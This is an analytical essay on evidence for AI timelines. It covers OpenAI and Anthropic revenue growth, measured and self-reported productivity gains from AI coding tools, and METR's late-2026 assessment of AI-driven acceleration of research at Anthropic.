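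Part of the difference comes from how the comparison was made. Naam used horizons that forecasters had extrapolated, not ones METR had measured. Company staff also know their own code, which could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Neither point explains why OpenAI's figure would grow so slowly. A few months of data from one company aren't conclusive, but if the gap keeps widening, extrapolating from METR's tasks will give dates that are too early for the work AI companies want to automate.

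## Revenue growth at frontier AI developers

Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving cited AI developers' revenue growth as one reason for expecting transformative AI sooner. Revenue avoids some of the problems with test scores because paying customers have decided that AI helps with their own work, which is messier than most benchmark tasks. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about sixtyfold between the start of 2024 and autumn 2026, faster than most forecasters had expected. But growth has slowed since the summer, and OpenAI's revenue hardly changed in October and November.

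### Why forecasters watch revenue

Annualised revenue is a company's recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. It shows the latest rate of sales, which is useful when sales can triple in a quarter, but one unusually good month can inflate it. Epoch AI's *AI companies* database collects such figures from company statements and press reports, and Epoch cautions that no single figure is completely reliable.

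Companies also calculate run rate differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times a month's subscription revenue, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Forlini (2026) for the article *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A company can train a model to do well on a known test, but that doesn't make customers pay for it. He thinks prices are more likely to understate AI's value than to exaggerate it, because competition from open models keeps prices low.

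Revenue also helps pay for the next models. Wiblin points out that growing sales attract investors, and that profits on those sales can fund research and training. In *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI describes the resulting loop, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better AI.

### How fast revenue has grown

The table combines Epoch AI's figures with later ones from press reports and Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing. Some entries are rounded, so some rows don't add up exactly.

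| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2 billion | About $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Start of 2025 | $5 billion | $1 billion | $6.5 billion |
| July–August 2025 | $13 billion | $5 billion | $18 billion |
| Start of 2026 | About $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | Over $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| End of September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | $71 billion | $121 billion |
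| End of October 2026 | About $50 billion | $81 billion | $131 billion |

According to You and Bye, total revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 7.5-fold a year by August 2026. The 2026 rate falls to nearly sixfold when measured to the end of October, but is still faster than in 2025.

Most of the speedup came from Anthropic. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic had grown tenfold a year since its annualised revenue reached $1 billion, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. Anthropic's rate had been closer to sevenfold since July 2025, and Epoch suggested that a slowdown might have begun. But Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the next quarter and reached $47 billion in May.

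Anthropic's growth slowed more clearly in the summer. Its actual revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is a rise of 47%, after 144% the quarter before. At that rate, revenue would still grow about 4.6-fold a year. Anthropic warned investors that its annualised revenue would grow more slowly in future, possibly much more slowly.

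OpenAI's revenue rose 50% between the second and third quarters and then stalled, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Insiders blamed the stall on the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and on customers not increasing their spending.

In the spring, Todd wondered what would happen once Anthropic earned most of the two companies' revenue and could no longer grow by taking customers from OpenAI. Anthropic might keep growing tenfold a year, which would speed up the whole industry's growth, or it might slow to roughly OpenAI's rate. The two grew almost equally fast in the third quarter, which favours a slowdown. But Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose 14% in October alone, and the early-2026 episode is a reason not to read too much into one slow quarter.

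### Two ways to count the same sale

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion. In October, Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. The higher figure was an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

When a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's share as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some sales made through cloud providers. Both methods follow standard accounting rules.

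The $131 billion total therefore adds figures that aren't quite comparable. OpenAI's revenue was 40% higher when counted Anthropic's way. If Anthropic's method raises its own revenue by the same proportion, its $81 billion would be about $58 billion by OpenAI's method, and the total would be about $108 billion. This correction is rough because the two companies may rely on cloud partners to different degrees.

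The difference matters less for growth rates, as long as each company keeps to one method. But a reader who compared September's $70 billion with November's $50 billion would wrongly conclude that revenue had collapsed.

### Revenue against the forecasts

Until the summer of 2026, almost everyone underestimated frontier AI developers' revenue, including the developers themselves. Anthropic projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its main forecast and $4 billion in its optimistic one. The Information reported that the company's annualised revenue had passed $4 billion by mid-2025.

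Superforecasters expected the two companies to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd notes that the total was already $100 billion by July. Under OpenAI's method, the total might have been only about $86 billion in the summer, so it may have passed the forecast slightly later than he suggests. By the end of October it was above $90 billion even under that method.

The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $71 billion a year by the end of that month, or roughly $51 billion after the same correction, and OpenAI also passed the scenario's figure. Yet the AI Futures Project estimated in August that overall AI progress was only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. Revenue can therefore exceed a forecast even when AI progress is slower than expected.

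More recent forecasts, by contrast, were too high. In July, Wiblin thought the two companies were on track to pass a combined $200 billion by the end of the year, and Todd's median forecast was $225 billion, which he later suspected was too high. If OpenAI stays at $50 billion, Anthropic would have to grow from $81 billion to $150 billion in two months to reach even the lower figure. OpenAI's revenue at the end of November was also about 20% below the company's own target.

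### From capability scores to revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added revenue as one of three inputs for dating the Automated Coder. It compared the leading AI company's annualised revenue with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points:

revenue = R × 10^((ECI − E)/15)

Here *R* is the revenue when the index is *E*. Each extra point corresponds to about 17% more revenue. The group estimates that the index rises about 15 points a year, which implies tenfold revenue growth a year. Because the forecast ties revenue to ability rather than directly to the date, it can change if data centre construction slows down or AI speeds up AI research.

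The group's forecasters nevertheless assume that the leading company's revenue is now growing only fivefold to sevenfold a year. They expect Anthropic's revenue growth to slow soon and point out that better models were not the only cause of its past growth. A company can also earn more by using a larger share of its chips to serve customers, or by making more profit on each sale.

Wiblin reports that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the chips that answer customers' requests, rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026, though people disagree about which costs to include. The chip cost of each dollar of revenue thus fell from 62 cents to about 30, so the same spending on chips brought in about twice as much revenue. Doubling revenue per dollar of chip spending again would require a margin of 85%.

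Over roughly the same year, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about sixteenfold, from $3 billion to $47 billion. If higher margins account for a factor of two, spending on serving customers must have grown about eightfold. But according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's total compute spending grew only fourfold a year. The remaining factor of two would have come from giving customers a larger share of the compute, and that share also can't keep growing for long.

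Without those two sources of growth, revenue would grow about as fast as compute spending. The third quarter's rate of 4.6-fold a year was not far above that. So the group's assumption of five- to sevenfold annual growth looks more reasonable than tenfold, and may be slightly high.

A better model also doesn't always bring its developer more money. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models on ECI in November, but OpenAI's revenue stayed flat. According to Forlini, one early tester recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding instead. Astra was still new, though, so its effect on sales may not have shown yet.

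Revenue also lags behind AI's abilities because customers take time to adopt new tools. According to You and Bye, it would probably keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving. In the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900, about as fast as its revenue. This suggests that much of the revenue growth came from AI spreading to more large customers, although some of the added customers were probably existing ones whose spending had passed $100,000.

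### What a burst of growth can't show

In the three months to May 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 116 in a year. Wiblin calculated that if this continued, the company's revenue would equal world economic output in early 2028. He meant this to show how extreme the growth was, not to forecast revenue.

If the same calculation starts a few months later, from $81 billion in October with 4.6-fold annual growth, Anthropic would reach today's world output of roughly $120 trillion in 2031. One newer quarter of data moves the date by more than three years, so such a short period is a poor basis for a forecast.

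You and Bye make a more cautious version of the argument. If frontier AI revenue keeps tripling every year, it would "very naively" take about six years to match the size of today's world economy, so either growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy. This is correct, but forecasters can't use it to judge which is more likely. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely double it in a year, which suggests a slowdown, but OpenAI and Anthropic have been exceptions for several years.

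OpenAI's history is a closer comparison. Its revenue was $28 million in 2022 and reached an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, with help from ChatGPT. Growth then slowed to about threefold in 2024. The jump in 2026 may be a similar burst, caused by coding agents becoming good enough to use. Whether another burst follows depends on how soon AI becomes good enough for other large markets, such as office work outside software.

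For now, the revenue is better evidence of AI's ability in programming than in other work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic overtook OpenAI largely because of its coding tools. METR's time horizons measure much the same skill, so a forecaster who treats the two as separate signs of general progress partly counts coding ability twice.

High revenue doesn't show that a product can replace workers in general. Amazon's cloud business took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $184 billion. That is well above the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but cloud computing can't do most people's jobs.

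Revenue also depends on prices and chip supply. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, according to Nolan. When prices fall, AI can do much more work without revenue rising much. When chips are scarce, as they were in 2026, a company may be unable to serve all the customers who want to pay.

### Whether the demand is real

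Anthropic doesn't seem to be increasing its revenue by selling below cost. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that the company's revenue per dollar of compute cost rose from $0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 two quarters later. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic then lost $567 million in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, points to the cost of renting chips at short notice, which is much higher than under long-term contracts. A further $2 billion went on accounting charges for matching employees' donations. The loss seems to reflect scarce chips more than weak demand, but it shows that growth can become expensive when supply runs short.

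OpenAI is a weaker example of profitable demand. Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. That figure covers more than the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI sells its models at a loss.

Chip rental prices are separate evidence of demand. The cost of renting a given amount of compute has historically fallen about 30% a year. But the price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's supply of compute was tripling every year. Wiblin thinks AI's usefulness is probably growing faster than the supply of chips.

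Todd explains why rents could keep rising. An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in spring 2026, and he estimates it could run ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. If AI could do everything a remote office worker does, companies might pay rents closer to a typical American office wage of $50 an hour. Rents are still far below that, which is consistent with AI being useful for some tasks but not yet able to replace most workers.

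AI companies rent chips to serve customers, but also for research and training, which they often pay for with investors' money. Ehsan notes that some of what Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as payments for cloud services, so it is hard to tell how much of the demand for chips would exist without the investment. This weakens the evidence from chip rents more than the evidence from Anthropic's revenue, which comes from its customers.

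Investors are betting on more growth. Wiblin puts the industry's capital spending at about $600 billion in 2026 and estimates that the resulting data centres would need to bring in about $600 billion a year, because chips don't last long. The whole generative AI market was bringing in close to $200 billion a year in August. That revenue would have to triple, which would be difficult but wouldn't require AI that can do every job.

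Anthropic's spending commitments are also weak evidence that its leaders expect transformative AI within a few years. The company has committed to spending $900.9 billion, nearly all of it on compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The part due by 2030 averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than October's annualised revenue. Anthropic would also have to cover its other costs, but it could meet these commitments with far less than tenfold revenue growth.

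### The fall in AI shares

AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, partly because of news about revenue. One drop came on 8 October, after reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion rather than $70 billion (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). Investors had overestimated OpenAI's revenue, but customers were spending as much as before.

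The news on 4 December was more significant because it suggested that OpenAI had stopped growing. Nvidia's shares fell 8% that day, and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, fell 12%. The appearance of Nvidia's chief executive before a Senate committee the day before had also hurt its shares. Anthropic's shares were roughly flat and still 45% above their price when the company went public in November, so investors had not given up on AI developers in general.

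Share prices are an indirect guide to AI progress because they depend on how much profit each company will keep, and strong competition can pass most of AI's benefits on to customers. A fall in share prices could mean that investors expect less from the technology, or only that they expect it to be cheap.

Lower share prices could still delay AI by making it harder to raise money for chips. OpenAI is already struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. But a source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for almost three years at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit before it went public. A long slump would therefore probably delay milestones forecast for the 2030s more than those forecast for 2027 or 2028.

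## First-hand use of AI tools and measured productivity

In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said of AI agents, "They just don't work." In November he still wrote about 80% of his code by hand, but in December he left about 80% to agents, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Emily Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving cited "my own day-to-day use of AI" as a reason for expecting transformative AI sooner. Daily use teaches people things that benchmarks miss, but users are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, and the gains researchers have measured are smaller than the ones users report.

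### What users notice

People who use AI at work learn how long it takes to explain a task, check the result and fix it, which benchmark scores don't measure. Even after he changed his mind, Karpathy advised programmers to watch agents "like a hawk". He found that they make wrong assumptions and build on them, rarely ask for clarification, and may write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. The 1,000-line program might still pass every automatic test and so count as a success on a benchmark.

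Users can also find that a tool suddenly becomes worth using, even if the technology improves steadily. Wiblin thinks this happened with the agents of December 2025 because the chance of a mistake at each step fell until delegating a well-specified task was faster than doing it. He points out that these agents involved no obvious breakthrough, such as an ability to keep learning on the job. Suppose a job has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 37% of such jobs, and halving its error rate raises that to 61%. A programmer who delegates only when success is more likely than failure would go from never using the agent for such jobs to always using it.

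Karpathy's reversal is therefore stronger evidence that agents had become useful than that progress had sped up. It still counts against longer timelines, because he had expected agents to need another decade of work. Anyone who shared that expectation had a good reason to move their forecasts earlier.

Oehlsen's experience could add different evidence, because a grantmaker's work involves a lot of reading, writing and judgement, which the best-known benchmarks barely cover. But Oehlsen didn't say which tasks AI had helped with, so other people can't tell how much the experience should change their forecasts.

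### How experience misleads

People tend to give AI the tasks it does well, and they remember a new tool's successes more than its routine failures. Users also get better with practice. Business Today (2025) reported that Karpathy thought AI could make developers "10X more powerful" if they learned to manage agents, prompts and permissions. Some of the improvement a user notices may therefore come from practice rather than a better model.

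Users don't notice some errors. Karpathy says that agents now make fewer simple syntax mistakes and more "subtle conceptual errors", which may take time to fix only weeks later. He also says that AI mainly lets him do more, rather than work faster, because he can take on projects that weren't worth the effort before. The time AI saves on those projects overstates its value, since he would otherwise have skipped them.

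### The 2025 trial

METR produced the best evidence of how far first-hand experience can mislead. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 programmers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

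Each developer listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each one, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because developers listed each task before the coin toss, having AI couldn't affect which tasks they chose.

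The developers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Adjusted for differences in difficulty, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts overestimated the savings even more, with economists predicting a 39% reduction in time and machine learning experts 38%.

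The developers predicted fairly well how long each task would take, with correlations of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times. They misjudged only the effect of AI, probably because nobody does the same task both with and without AI and compares the times. Some also found working with AI less effortful, which could make a slow task feel quick.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

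Becker and colleagues found the slowdown with early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well. They think AI could have helped a lot with small new projects or unfamiliar code. In an earlier trial at Google, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time 96 engineers needed for a set task by about 21%, though with a wide confidence interval. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up may matter more today than the slowdown, because users of newer tools are no better able to tell how long the work would have taken without them.

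### Why the 2026 data are probably too low

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI cut task times by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones. Those figures correspond to an uplift of about 1.2 and 1.04, where 1 means no change in speed. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no effect.

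METR thinks the true uplift was probably higher. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that more developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

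Leaving out a single task of that kind can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, the measured uplift is 1.05. Across all nine, AI cuts the total from 36 hours to about 17, an uplift of roughly 2.

The recorded data give this explanation some support. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. But even the developer who seemed to gain most was only 25% faster, so a much larger average gain would have to come from the people and tasks missing from the data.

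METR has since run a study that didn't require anyone to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The pilot measured this improvement directly instead of relying on guesses, but it covered only one easily checked task and didn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

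### Speed and value

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed, but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on how the value question was worded. As an example of this gap, METR describes a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer to build by hand but that the project hardly needed.

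Epoch AI makes a similar point about estimates of the time AI saves engineers, noting that without AI they would have built less or built something different. METR (2026) also estimated time savings from records of seven staff members' Claude Code sessions. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the researcher who made them thought the true effect on productivity was substantially smaller.

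Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions about value. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated.

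### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's surveys of its staff show a steep rise in uplift over eight months.

| Published | Who answered | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, from an August survey | 132 engineers and researchers | 1.5 |
| November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5 | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2, mean above 3 |
| February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Median 2, mean 2.5 |
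| April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview | About 130 people in a Slack poll | Geometric mean 4 |

The August figure appears in The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, and a forum post by wunan discusses the November figure. Anthropic published the April figure in the Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026).

METR suspects that Anthropic's staff are estimating how long their current tasks would take without AI. That would exaggerate the gain, because they would never have done some of those tasks by hand. In the August survey, staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people using the tools.

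Surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is, depending on what the company asks and why. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and used the answers to argue that the model posed little risk. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability staff could choose was "below 50%". The questionnaire stated that Anthropic would use it to help rule a dangerous capability in or out. Anthropic then followed up with the five people whose answers implied more risk. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but thought the process could still bias the results.

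In the system card, Anthropic put the effect of AI on overall progress well short of a doubling, and it didn't interpret the answer of 4 as a fourfold increase in its overall pace. Research can't go four times faster if people still spend half their time on work that AI doesn't speed up. Anthropic also said that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. Greenblatt guessed that Mythos helped about as much as if all of Anthropic's staff worked 1.55 times as fast at everything.

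### From lines of code to research

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote METR's original study of time horizons, tried to estimate uplift without relying on self-reports. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) asked how much more research this implied, assuming that AI helped only with coding. His simplest model is:

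uplift = M^β

Here *M* is the factor by which code output increased, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. They may not, so Kwa also varied how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and running experiments.

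| How well code substitutes for other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Well | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will spend less time coding, so AI must have sped up coding enormously for them to produce eight times as much code. If it substitutes well, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7.

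All these results assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces Kwa's estimate to about 2. Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by the simple formula.

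Kwa thinks such large corrections are unlikely and settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. He points out that code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. More verbose code probably can't explain most of that increase. But staff may have written more code because doing so had become easy or fun, and Kwa assumes in his models that they use their time sensibly. Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by checking how much of the new code it needs.

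Even with an uplift of 2.8, AI research would be only about 1.8 times as fast if the amount of computing power stayed the same, according to a formula that Kwa takes from Greenblatt. The speedup is smaller than the uplift because research also needs computing power.

### Level and trend

Self-reports are a poor guide to the level of uplift. In the 2025 trial, developers thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but it made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's figure of 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7. If the staff were also reporting speed rather than value, METR's survey suggests dividing again by 1.5 to 2.1, which leaves an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.8. This correction is rough because it combines results from different people and tools. Greenblatt's guess falls within that range and Kwa's estimate is above it, but both are far below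 4.

Surveys can still show the trend if people always overstate their uplift by the same factor, since a reported rise from 2 to 4 would still mean that uplift had doubled. But Anthropic surveyed different groups each time, and the bias may grow as staff use AI for more tasks that they would once have skipped. METR asked its respondents about both March 2025 and March 2026 in the same words, and the median answer rose only from 1.3 to 2. They had to rely on memory, though, and most didn't work at a leading AI company.

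Even a constant bias in self-reported uplift can mislead forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, who extrapolate the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. If reported uplift rises from 2 to 4, that gain triples, from 1 to 3. But if both reports are 1.5 times too high, the true gain rises fivefold, from 0.33 to 1.67. Correcting for the bias can therefore lower estimates of how useful AI is today while raising estimates of how fast its usefulness is growing. Forecasters can be fairly confident that uplift is rising, especially since METR's pilot measured an improvement between two models, but they can't determine how fast from self-reports.

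## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Most forecasts extend a past trend, which gives dates that are too late if AI now speeds up its own improvement. For that reason, many forecasters in November 2026 gave evidence of a speedup more weight than any test score or revenue figure. Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace doubles and stays there, the milestone arrives in five years. If the pace doubles again each year, it arrives in two and a half. If the pace falls back to the old one after one year at double speed, it arrives in nine.

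Acceleration, or how many times faster AI's capabilities are improving, is usually much smaller than researchers' uplift because research also needs computing power. METR measured acceleration directly at Anthropic in autumn 2026.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

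The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes models Anthropic never released, which METR dated by when most employees could start using them. From October 2025, AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval assumes that METR analysed the data correctly. Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speedup, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate the change, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on "around twice", but METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

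METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It thinks factors other than AI probably helped start the speedup in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. By that guess, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI weren't contributing to the speedup.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". In May, METR had criticised Anthropic's earlier risk report, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less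 than 1% in February. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind that figure, which counts work as led by Claude when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to withhold anything that could speed up other AI developers. METR saw key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but could not publish them. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so seeing it did not settle every question.

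Outsiders can partly check that Anthropic sped up, since its public models show a similar change on Epoch AI's index. But they can't check METR's 80% guess, because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it. That guess matters most to forecasters, because a speedup is likely to compound only if AI is driving it. At least one Anthropic researcher disagreed with the guess. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) points out that METR quotes a researcher who favoured a factor other than AI as the explanation, though the factor is redacted.

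The attribution therefore depends on trust in METR, which is funded by donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

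Anthropic had been claiming less than METR found. As a company about to sell shares to the public, it might have wanted investors to hear that its technology was improving fast, but it also had a reason to report a figure below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as an early warning threshold. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which Brinsa describes, its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

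METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the company might already have crossed the threshold. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had stated in its stock market filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The gap between the public and private versions is awkward for Anthropic, but it makes it less likely that METR's result came from exaggeration for investors.

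### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates in three steps that if AI has doubled overall progress, Anthropic's researchers must be working about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The first step splits growth in effective compute between training compute and better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, better algorithms must supply all of the extra progress. Where *f* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms, doubling the total requires:

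algorithmic speedup = 1 + 1/f

If overall progress has doubled in speed, algorithms must now be improving three times as fast if they supplied half of earlier progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, because overall progress may have less than doubled in speed and AI may not have caused all of the speedup.

The second step is to estimate how much more labour this faster algorithmic progress would require. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the pace of algorithmic progress varies with the square root of each. If experiment compute stays on its previous trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour (2² to 3²).

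Third, ideas get harder to find. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power roughly made up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while staff numbers grow at the old rate, so uplift has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift needed after several months at that pace may be about 10, though she says much more or much less is plausible. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, which is consistent with her estimate, but such reports have tended to be too high.

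Cotra compares an uplift of ten to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many staff would bring a much smaller uplift, because people get in each other's way.

Most of the result depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well. The table gives the labour uplift needed to double overall progress before the third step, using Cotra's method with different assumptions.

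| Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithmic speedup needed | Uplift if labour has 70% of the weight | Uplift if labour has 50% | Uplift if labour has 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21 |
| Half | 3 | 4.8 | 9 | 39 |
| One-third | 4 | 7.2 | 16 | 102 |

If experiment compute matters much more than labour, AI could have caused most of the doubling only if Anthropic's researchers now work 20 or 40 times as fast as they used to. It is more sensible to conclude that AI did not cause most of it, which makes METR's 80% harder to accept the more experiments matter.

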